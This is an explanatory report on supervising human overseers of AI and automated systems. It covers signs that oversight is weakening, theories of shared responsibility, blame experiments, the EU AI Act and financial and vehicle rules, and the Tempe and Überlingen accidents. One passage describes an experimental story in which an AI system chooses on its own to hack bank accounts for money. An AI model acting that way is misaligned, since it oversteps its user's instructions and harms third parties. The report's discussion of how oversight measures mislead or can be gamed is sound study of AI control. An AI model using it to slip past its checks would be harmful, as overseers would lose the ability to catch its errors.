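Managers can look for signs of each kind of weakening, but every sign has an innocent explanation or can look healthy when oversight is poor. Mitchell and colleagues propose the first four measures in this table, and the others follow from the cases above.

| Sign of weakening | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers may have become faster through practice, and a long review may only mean that the screen stayed open |
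| Operators reject fewer recommendations | The machine may have improved |
| Operators ask for less information when the stakes are high | They may already know the case well |
| Operators miss more planted errors | There may be too few planted errors to tell, or the errors may be harder than real ones |
| Operators do worse without the machine | They may have had harder cases that month |
| Staff record more exceptions to a rule | They may simply be recording them more honestly, and a fall may mean that someone has relaxed the rule |
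| The machine has changed since staff last trained on it | The change may be trivial, and completed training doesn't prove that staff can handle a major one |

The rejection rate is especially hard to interpret because it can fall either when the AI system improves or when operators miss more of its errors. If a system gives bad advice 10% of the time and operators catch 80% of it, they reject 8% of its recommendations (ignoring good advice that they reject by mistake). A fall to 4% could mean that the system now makes half as many errors. It could equally mean that operators now catch half as many, in which case the bad advice they accept has tripled from 2% to 6% of all recommendations.

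Planted errors can help distinguish between these explanations, because the manager knows how many there were. But a few planted errors give only weak evidence. With five, an operator who normally catches 80% of errors will miss at least two about 26% of the time. An operator who normally catches 40% will catch at least four about 9% of the time.

A real decline can also be too small to detect in one person's results. The Polish doctors averaged 34 colonoscopies each without AI in the second period. For a doctor with that many, a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would mean finding adenomas in about eight patients instead of ten, which is well within ordinary variation. A supervisor who reviewed each doctor separately would probably miss the decline, so someone has to combine the results to detect it.

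Measuring operators can also change how they work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use data on attention to judge workers' performance, and that a measure may become less useful once people have a reason to improve their scores. If operators know their manager expects them to reject 5% of recommendations, they can meet that target without reading any of them.

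## How is responsibility shared when several people could have prevented a harm?

Several people usually contribute to an accident that follows years of drift. In 2003, a Patriot missile killed an American pilot. The pilot might have lived if the Army had trained its crews better, if the crews had used semi-automatic mode, or if the officer above them had not ordered the launchers to ready status.

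Distinguishing two senses of "responsible" makes it easier to divide responsibility among several people. A person is *causally responsible* for a harm if something they did, or failed to do, helped to cause it. They are *morally responsible* if it is also fair to blame them for it. An operator who overheats a reactor by following advice based on a faulty sensor is causally responsible, but is hardly to blame if nothing could have revealed the fault. Sterz and colleagues argue that three of their conditions for effective oversight (power, knowledge and self-control) are together enough for moral responsibility. On their account, a well-meaning overseer who lacks one of these can't oversee the system effectively and can't fairly be blamed for the harm.

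### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the *problem of many hands*. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) explains that blaming individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever they did.

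Thompson thinks that we can hold individuals responsible much more often than we do, because many of their excuses are weak. One such excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Suppose two managers each approve an unsafe output target, and either approval would have been enough. Each can say that the other's approval made their own irrelevant. But if the excuse works for one, it works for both, and then nobody is responsible for the target. Thompson therefore counts a person's act as a cause if it would have been necessary had the others not acted.

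Ignorance is another common excuse. Thompson replies that executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Uber's managers could not have known what this operator would do that evening in Tempe, but they had reason to expect, from the earlier phone violations, that someone might do it.

Officials also say they had no choice, which usually means that they did not choose which options they had. A supervisor on an understaffed shift can't add another controller, but may be able to limit the traffic or warn the manager. In Thompson's view, having only bad options reduces what someone can be blamed for but does not remove all blame.

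Even after every excuse has been dealt with, the combined faults of individuals may seem too small to account for the damage, as with a large oil spill. Thompson's solution is to look at who designed the organisation, or who knew that its structure was dangerous and could have changed it but did not.

One objection is that organisations have many designers too, and some of them, such as the people who softened the Washington tower's rule on combining positions, may have moved on. Thompson accepts this and proposes that an organisation name particular people to oversee its structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. These people need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but the two requirements conflict because the best information often comes from friends on the inside. Naming overseers is a sensible way to prevent future accidents, but it does little to settle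 who was to blame for one that has already happened.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Thompson's problem is that too many people contributed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that with machines that learn, there may be nobody to blame at all. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
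2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control as long as it works as the manual describes. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it is in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer wrote a suitable algorithm, and the experience that misled the vehicle came after it landed.

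He also considers having an expert verify each decision, using the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer. He dismisses this because the system is meant for places that have no such expert. But an expert who can't check every diagnosis might still check a sample, which would make them responsible for noticing a pattern of errors, if not for each error.

Those who deny the gap can dispute the third step. A manager who installs a learning system may be unable to predict its next mistake, but can predict that it will make some. That is enough by Thompson's standard, and Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a machine without advertising its dangers. Harm can still follow when everyone took reasonable care, but this also happens with machines that don't learn. Matthias describes a technician who loses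 a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and says that nobody is responsible. So those who deny the gap seem to have the better argument about blame in most workplaces.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that both sides define the problem too narrowly. They distinguish four gaps, only the first of which is about blame:

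| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A self-driving car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to other people | A doctor can't tell a patient why an AI system led to a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A government relies on a private company's AI system, which outsiders can hardly examine |
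| Active responsibility | People who know that they must prevent harm, and are able and willing to do so | Managers consider only the technical benefits of an AI system |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies produced gaps like these long before machines could learn. They also warn against expecting one remedy to close all four. A compensation scheme might pay the patient, but the doctor still could not explain the diagnosis. A more explainable AI system would help the doctor but would not make the hospital's managers more careful. The fourth gap matters most for supervision because it opens before anyone is hurt, when a supervisor or manager can still act.

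### When the nearest person takes the blame

When no one is clearly responsible for a harm, people often blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

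*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, relays Elish's account of Air France 447, an airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. She traced the crash mainly to the interaction between the pilots and the automation, which no certification covers. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its own certification, so officially only the pilots could have failed. The paper predicts that if a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug, the hospital will likewise blame the nurse who had to check the chatbot for missing the error.

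But the nearest person is sometimes at fault. The operator in Tempe looks like a moral crumple zone because prosecutors charged her and not Uber, but she had chosen to look at her phone instead of the road. Calling someone a moral crumple zone therefore requires evidence about how much control they had. The term could also apply to a supervisor. If Uber had dismissed one for missing the operator's phone use, the supervisor could have replied that one person can't watch 16 operators.

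David Woods, an American researcher on human-machine systems, described how organisations put people in a *responsibility-authority double bind*, in which they have to achieve a result without the authority to control what produces it. For example, a plant might make its supervisor responsible for ensuring that operators check every recommendation, while the manager sets an output target that leaves no time for checking. The supervisor then cannot both ensure the checks and meet the target. Gaube and colleagues warn that such an arrangement also creates an illusion of human control, so people outside the plant may wrongly believe that it has a safeguard.

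*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) adds that giving people authority may not be enough. The machine may be too opaque for anyone to know when to overrule it, or chance may matter so much that overruling it rarely changes the result. The double bind does not excuse everything, either. By Thompson's reasoning, a supervisor who lacks the authority to lower the target is still to blame for not telling the manager about its effects.

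### Tracing an outcome to a person

*Meaningful human control* is meant to prevent both cases where nobody is blamed and cases where the wrong person is. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human "along the chain of design and operation".

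That person does not have to be the operator. In Tempe, it could be one of the engineers who delayed emergency braking by one second, or one of the managers who removed the second person from the car. An investigator who applies the condition has to consider them as well as the operator.

Tracing responsibility to "at least one" person is a weak requirement, because a company could meet it by naming the operator every time. Operators would then become crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. To prevent this, the person named must also have understood what the system could do and have been able to influence it. Even then, the condition doesn't determine how to divide responsibility between two people who both qualify.

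### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to calculate how far one person's choice was causally responsible for an outcome. They ask how many other things would have had to be different before that choice became decisive. If the smallest such number is *k*, then:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result by voting the other way, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. A choice that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

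Suppose a reactor overheats because neither the operator nor the supervisor stops it. If either could have stopped it alone, each person's inaction was decisive, and each scores 1. If stopping it required both of them to turn a key, neither could have prevented the harm alone. Each person's inaction would have been decisive with one change, if the other had turned their key, so each scores 1/2.

The manager who wrote the two-key rule can have a score as well:

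| Situation | Operator | Supervisor | Manager who chose the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop the reactor, and neither acts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both must act, and neither does | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both must act, and only the operator does | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the operator did everything possible to save the reactor. The supervisor could have saved it by turning the second key, and the manager could have saved it by requiring only one key.

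The scores in the first row add up to 2 because they are not shares of a fixed total, so the supervisor's failure doesn't reduce the operator's responsibility. This is a good answer to someone who says that a colleague could have acted too. But the scoring in the second row would let a company lower everyone's score by making its machines harder to stop. If a plant required ten people to agree to a shutdown and none of them acted, each would score only 1/10.

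The formula matches some of the intuitions people have about responsibility. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado tested it with a game in which groups counted triangles. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that it predicted how people assigned responsibility within groups better than two simpler models did.

A person's degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*. This is the person's expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before they acted. Suppose that in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

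In the example of the reactor that either person could stop, suppose the supervisor thought there was a 5% chance of a fault and an 80% chance that the operator would deal with it. The supervisor's degree of blame for doing nothing is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the operator trusted the supervisor in the same way, the operator's degree of blame would also be 0.01. Each scored 1 for responsibility but has almost no blame, because each relied on the other. People who share a monitoring task similarly check less.

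Chockler and Halpern's solution is to ask what a person *should* have believed. They give the example of a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame for a patient's death is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and measured the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, a supervisor who should have looked at a second temperature sensor and known that the operator had stopped checking may have a degree of blame close to 1. The calculation can't determine what the supervisor should have known, which depends on the supervisor's duties and how much time there was to carry them out.

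The first formula also omits duty, workload and power. A cleaner who walked past the stop button would score 1, the same as the operator. A supervisor who was dealing with a fire at another reactor would also score 1, unless the analyst excluded acting because it was an unreasonable alternative. The manager appears in the table only because the analyst treated the rule as something that could have been different, rather than as fixed. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions omit intentions and the alternatives people had, and that moral judgement needs both.

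### Measuring a person's influence

Douer and Meyer measure something else, which is how much a person usually affects what a human and a machine do together. Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the action that follows. Their measure uses *entropy*, written *H*, which is the uncertainty about something in bits. The human's share is the part of the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the recommendation:

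human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

The share is 0 if the operator always follows the recommendation, because nothing remains uncertain, and 1 if the operator's action is unrelated to the recommendation.

For example, suppose an AI system recommends stopping a reactor in half of all cases and continuing in the other half. The operator overrules one recommendation in ten, equally often in both directions. Before we know the recommendation, either action is equally likely, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Afterwards there is a 90% chance of one action and a 10% chance of the other:

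*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The operator's share is about 47%, although the operator overruled only 10% of the recommendations. The share is higher because even occasional overruling makes the result of every case less certain. If the operator overruled only 1% of the recommendations, the share would be 8%.

Douer and Meyer's model has one human, but the same arithmetic can include a supervisor. If a supervisor reverses one in a hundred of the operator's decisions, regardless of what the operator decided, the supervisor's share of the responsibility is 8%, the operator's 41% and the AI system's 51%.

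These shares measure how much influence each person had, not how well they used it. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. An operator who carefully checked every recommendation and agreed with them all would have a share of 0%, the same as one who accepted them all without checking. A supervisor who trained the operators so well that their decisions never needed reversing would also have a share of 0%.

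The measure is more useful for testing a promise of human control before a system goes into use. In Douer and Meyer's calculations for a weapon system, the human's share fell below 20% once the automation was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects. When the two were equally able, the share was 40% to 60% if both were good at the task and 60% to 80% if both were poor, because a poor machine's advice adds little. The human always made the final decision, but could still have very little influence on the outcome because a sensible person defers to a much better machine.

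The calculations assume that the human knows how good the machine is and makes the best use of it. They also assume that neither the human nor the machine changes over time, which drift makes doubtful. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did in two laboratory experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with both people's actual influence and how much they felt they had contributed. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better machine to help them. They relied on it too little, which gave them more influence and made the results worse.

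The two measures can give very different numbers for the same person without contradiction. An operator who overrules one recommendation in a hundred has a usual share of 8%, but may still have been the one person who could have prevented a particular accident, with a degree of responsibility of 1. An investigator of that accident needs the degree of responsibility, while a manager deciding whether the operator is a real safeguard needs the usual share.

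### Whom people blame

Recent experiments show that people don't simply blame the machine, and that the division depends on what they know about who decided what.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people considered a mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either a human and an AI system or two humans. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves. This was apparently because they saw the AI system as less autonomous, and so less able to have done otherwise.

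In the story used in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), an AI system hacks into bank accounts to make money for its user. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, participants blamed the user more, by 87 points to 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI system chose to hack the accounts, they blamed the AI system more, by 74 to 50. This story states who decided what, whereas nothing about the bank's mistake in the earlier study pointed to either member of the team. That difference could explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. People may blame whoever they think had a choice, and assume that this was the human when they aren't told.

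Blame that people place on a machine may shift to its user or to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the AI system itself. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27% to 73% of the cases in which people had blamed the AI system, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim rather than to the company. This is close to what Elish described, except that the blame can also reach someone who never operated the machine.

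Overseers feel more responsible when they have a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch a simulated delivery drone and choose an action in each of ten emergencies. A support system left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People left with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but they made better decisions because that action was nearly always the right one. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six.

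That finding is worrying because every action in the last emergency led to a crash, including the ones that looked plausible. People with several buttons to choose from may therefore accept responsibility for a harm that none of the buttons could have prevented. A company could exploit this by giving its operators choices that make no difference.

None of these studies included a supervisor, and Faas and colleagues note that they did not ask about the overseer's organisation. The nearest evidence comes from another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, which added the AI system's developer to the story. Participants then saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI system as less of one. Mentioning a supervisor might similarly reduce the blame placed on an operator. Researchers could test this by describing the Tempe crash to two groups and telling only one of them that the supervisors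 rarely reviewed the video.

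## Whom does the law hold answerable?

A court or regulator can hold someone answerable only for a duty the law has given them, whereas jurors in an experiment can blame anyone the story mentions. Some laws give the duty to the organisation that uses a machine and let the organisation choose its overseers. Others make the organisation name a supervisor or senior manager, whom a regulator can punish personally.

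### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. It divides the duty of oversight between the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official copy of the amended text, requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may not help much. In Skitka's flight simulator study, telling crews to verify the automated aid's advice did not significantly reduce their errors.

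The supplier can build these safeguards into the system or specify measures for the customer to carry out. In the second case, oversight depends on staffing that the supplier doesn't control. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore gives duties to the customer, which the Act calls the *deployer*. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend its use and alert the authorities. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

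Article 26 resembles the rule that nobody should have responsibility without authority and ability. But it sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, and it doesn't require anyone to supervise the operator. A hospital could assign oversight to the radiologist who uses the AI system and have nobody check the radiologist. "Support" might include enough time and a supervisor to call, but the Act doesn't define it. The Commission may clarify this, because the 2026 amendments require it to publish guidelines on Article 26.

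The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must verify a match "separately" before the deployer acts on it. The word "separately" is valuable because it seems to require independent checks. But police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users, are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

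Confirming that overseers exist is much easier than confirming that they are effective. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Uber, for example, could have passed a checklist by presenting a chart of its supervisors in Tempe.

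Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mainly gave Brussels more time.

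The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. The high-risk rules will not apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. An employer that buys a hiring tool in 2029 may therefore have no duty under Article 26 if the vendor sold the same model to someone else in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were already on the market.

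Besides changing the date, the amendments removed machines from the Act's main rules and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The provisions it must reflect include Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled press would therefore have to design it for oversight, but those rules would not require the factory to choose a competent overseer. General workplace safety law would still apply to the factory.

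### Supervisors at US brokerage firms

American securities rules are much more detailed about supervisors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates US brokerage firms, whose staff sell and trade investments. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to write supervisory procedures and to designate licensed supervisors, called registered principals, with authority to oversee each type of business. The firm must also assign every registered representative to a particular supervisor. Supervisors generally may not supervise their own work or report to someone they supervise. These limits are meant to prevent the kind of conflict that Uber's head of operations had as its safety manager.

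Final responsibility stays with the firm, but individuals can be liable too. The law firm Moore & Van Allen says that a person's liability depends on the supervisory responsibility their employer gave them, expressly or by implication. Supervisors must investigate "red flags" and act reasonably on them. By that standard, the supervisors in Tempe would have had little liability for one operator with a clean record, but 18 phone violations across the programme would have been a red flag that someone had a duty to investigate.

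According to a 2022 notice quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA on Supervision* (2022), FINRA will look first to senior business managers and supervisors. It will charge a chief compliance officer with failing to supervise only if the firm gave that officer supervisory duties and the officer did not carry them out reasonably.

FINRA wrote the rule for people, and an AI agent is not one of the "associated persons" whom a firm must supervise. The regulator has responded mostly with advice:

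- FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its rules are technology neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI.
- FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them.
- If a firm uses generative AI to supervise its staff, its procedures "may consider" the model's reliability and accuracy, in FINRA words quoted by DLA Piper (2025).
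- FINRA's oversight report for 2027 suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*.

A quarter of firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. To establish that a firm broke Rule 3110 by giving nobody the authority to stop its agents, FINRA would have to show that the firm's whole supervisory system was not reasonably designed. This may be easier after an agent has done harm.

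### Senior managers at British banks

Britain's Senior Managers regime makes named senior people in financial firms answerable. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis and the rigging of the LIBOR interest rate, when executives could often say that the failure had happened below them. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and banks and other large firms must also map who is responsible for what.

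If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager for that area, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this plan in 2016. The regime does roughly what Thompson recommended for the problem of many hands, by settling in advance whose job it is to prevent a failure.

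In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. TSB was later fined £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for how he supervised the platform's supplier, not for anything he did to the software. The regulator found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready to run the platform.

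The regulators have applied the regime to AI without creating a separate post for it. In a 2024 statement on AI, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pointed to the senior managers who already answer for technology and risk. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Managers have good reason to want this guidance, because "reasonable steps" is a vague standard when nobody can predict a model's individual mistakes.

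### Companies behind driverless cars

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some cars will be able to travel without anyone aboard having to be ready to drive. A *licensed operator* will then be responsible for detecting problems during the journey and making sure that someone responds. The operator is a company, not the remote worker who assists the car, and it must be of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job safely. If a remote worker in Britain gave a wrong answer like the one in Austin, the regulator could question the company's training and staffing as well as the worker's judgement.

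A company, usually the car's manufacturer or developer, answers for how the car drives itself. Some cars will still have a *user-in-charge*, a person who must take over when the car signals. While the car is driving itself, that person is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving. This should keep some people from becoming moral crumple zones, meaning people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

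But the immunity covers only cars that the government has authorised as safe enough to drive themselves. A person watching an experimental car, as the operator in Tempe was, would not be immune. The government says it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and many of the licensed operator's detailed duties depend on regulations made under the Act.

### Tempe and Überlingen

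Prosecutors in the county where the Tempe crash happened passed the decision on whether to charge Uber to another Arizona county, because they had worked with the company on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the second county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but recommended further investigation of the operator. Her letter did not explain this finding in detail, and she wrote it eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's supervision.

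In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the television show and had been looking at work messages on a second phone. No jury tested this account, because in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and prosecutors charged nobody else.

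A Swiss court looked above the operator for responsibility after a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren. Controllers in Zurich, employed by the Swiss company Skyguide, were responsible for that airspace. Two were on duty, but one had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights. The other was covering two workstations and guiding a delayed aircraft to land. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and disrupted his telephone lines, so German controllers who saw the danger could not reach him.

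The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the airliner to descend. The airliner's own collision-avoidance system then advised a climb, while the cargo jet's advised a descent. The airliner's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. German investigators counted the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to follow it among the immediate causes. They also found that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated leaving one controller to work alone at night.

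In February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. Prosecutors later charged eight other Skyguide employees. In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them of negligent homicide and acquitted the other four. Three of those convicted, all managers, received suspended prison sentences of 12 months, and the fourth received a fine.

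It is tempting to conclude that Swiss law is tougher on managers than Arizona law, but the cases differ in other ways that could explain the outcomes:

| | Tempe | Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Why one person worked alone | The company had openly chosen it | Managers had tolerated an unofficial practice |
| What that person did | Looked away from the road, against company rules | Tried to do two jobs with failing equipment |
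| Could prosecutors charge that person? | Yes | No, because he was dead |
| When prosecutors decided about those above | Before the accident investigators reported | After the accident investigators reported |

The second row probably matters most. The controller's overload followed directly from what his managers had allowed. In Tempe, the operator's choice came between the managers' decision and the death, which makes a homicide case against the managers much harder to prove. The last row is more troubling, because the evidence about Uber's missing spot checks became public only after the prosecutor had cleared the company.

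### Does punishment make people safer or quieter?

A manager who expects to answer personally for a failure has a reason to look for it first. The experiments on shared monitoring support part of this argument, since people kept checking when they expected feedback on their own performance. Evidence about senior managers is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the Senior Managers regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. But these firms were answering their own regulator, and they had no similar firms outside the regime to compare themselves with.

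Workplace inspections provide better evidence that enforcement can work. In a 2012 paper in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with similar ones it had not chosen. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries. However, the inspectors could fine the companies and did not single out managers, so the result supports enforcement in general more than it supports naming people.

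The argument against punishing operators is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, which leaves supervisors and managers with less to learn from. For example, Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 near miss at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in which nobody was hurt. According to the controllers' international federation, incident reports from Dutch controllers then fell by about half. Denmark, by contrast, passed a law in 2001 that protected people in aviation who reported their own mistakes. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 industry guide, states that Danish controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the law's first year.

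Both examples have weaknesses. The federation represents controllers and opposed the prosecution. The Danish law also made reporting compulsory and confidential, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase, though an increase that large is hard to dismiss.

The number of reports can't settle the argument by itself, because punishment could reduce both mistakes and the share of them that controllers report. Suppose controllers make 100 mistakes a year and report 40% of them, so their manager sees 40 reports. A harsher policy cuts mistakes by 10% but halves the share reported. Controllers now make 90 mistakes and report 18. The manager sees reports fall by 55% and may think the policy is a great success, although unreported mistakes have risen from 60 to 72.

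A law can punish managers and still protect operators who report, because the evidence about reporting concerns operators who made honest mistakes, while the Senior Managers regime is aimed at people who set the conditions for those mistakes. EU aviation law protects people who report incidents from most punishment by their employers and the state, unless they acted wilfully or with serious disregard for an obvious risk. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, which makes withholding information riskier for them than disclosing it.

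Senior people can still suppress reports from below. In 2018 British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. That complaint concerned a senior recruit rather than a machine, but managers have the same motive to suppress reports wherever their liability depends on what they knew. A controller who reports working alone at night admits only to following custom, but the report is also proof that the manager knew of the practice. Protecting the controller therefore leaves the manager more exposed to liability, with a stronger reason to change the practice or discourage the report.

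## How should the supervision of operators be designed?

Laws mostly leave employers to decide what supervisors see, what they may stop and whose work they check. The evidence on these choices is uneven. Researchers have studied planted test cases at airports for years, while the evidence for independent safety staff comes mostly from accident investigations.

### What the supervisor sees

The supervisor in the Washington tower judged a controller's workload partly by listening to a loudspeaker. A display could have shown him how many aircraft the controller was handling. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers do worse when signs of trouble arrive late or are scattered across several systems, so a good display shows these signs together, early enough for someone to act.

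The easiest mistake is to show averages. If a remote assistance centre answers 199 requests in 5 seconds each and one in 200 seconds, the average is about 6 seconds. That looks excellent, but one vehicle waited more than three minutes for help. Similarly, if seven operators each overrule 5% of a machine's recommendations and an eighth overrules none, the team's average of 4.4% looks normal.

| Show | Rather than |
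|---|---|
| The oldest unanswered request, and how long it can safely wait | The average wait |
| Each operator's open tasks and time since a break | The team's average workload |
| Every unresolved alarm, sorted by severity and age | The number of alarms |
| Each operator's override rate, next to the machine's measured error rate | The team's override rate |
| The share of planted errors that operators catch | How confident operators feel |

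The last row matters because operators' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the system's faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code with no visible sign of failure. When they missed faults, they were often still highly confident.

Override rates can also mislead. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors is not reviewing its work. That is fair only over a long period, because a machine that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 cases. An operator's override rate can also match the machine's error rate even if the operator overrules correct recommendations and accepts incorrect ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining override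 rates with a close reading of individual cases.

A display also takes up attention. A supervisor who studies five figures for each of eight operators has 40 to read and less time to watch the room. Showing only the exceptions and keeping the rest a click away is probably better. Someone then has to set the thresholds, though, and low thresholds will produce alarms that people learn to ignore.

### Who can stop the machine, and who is next

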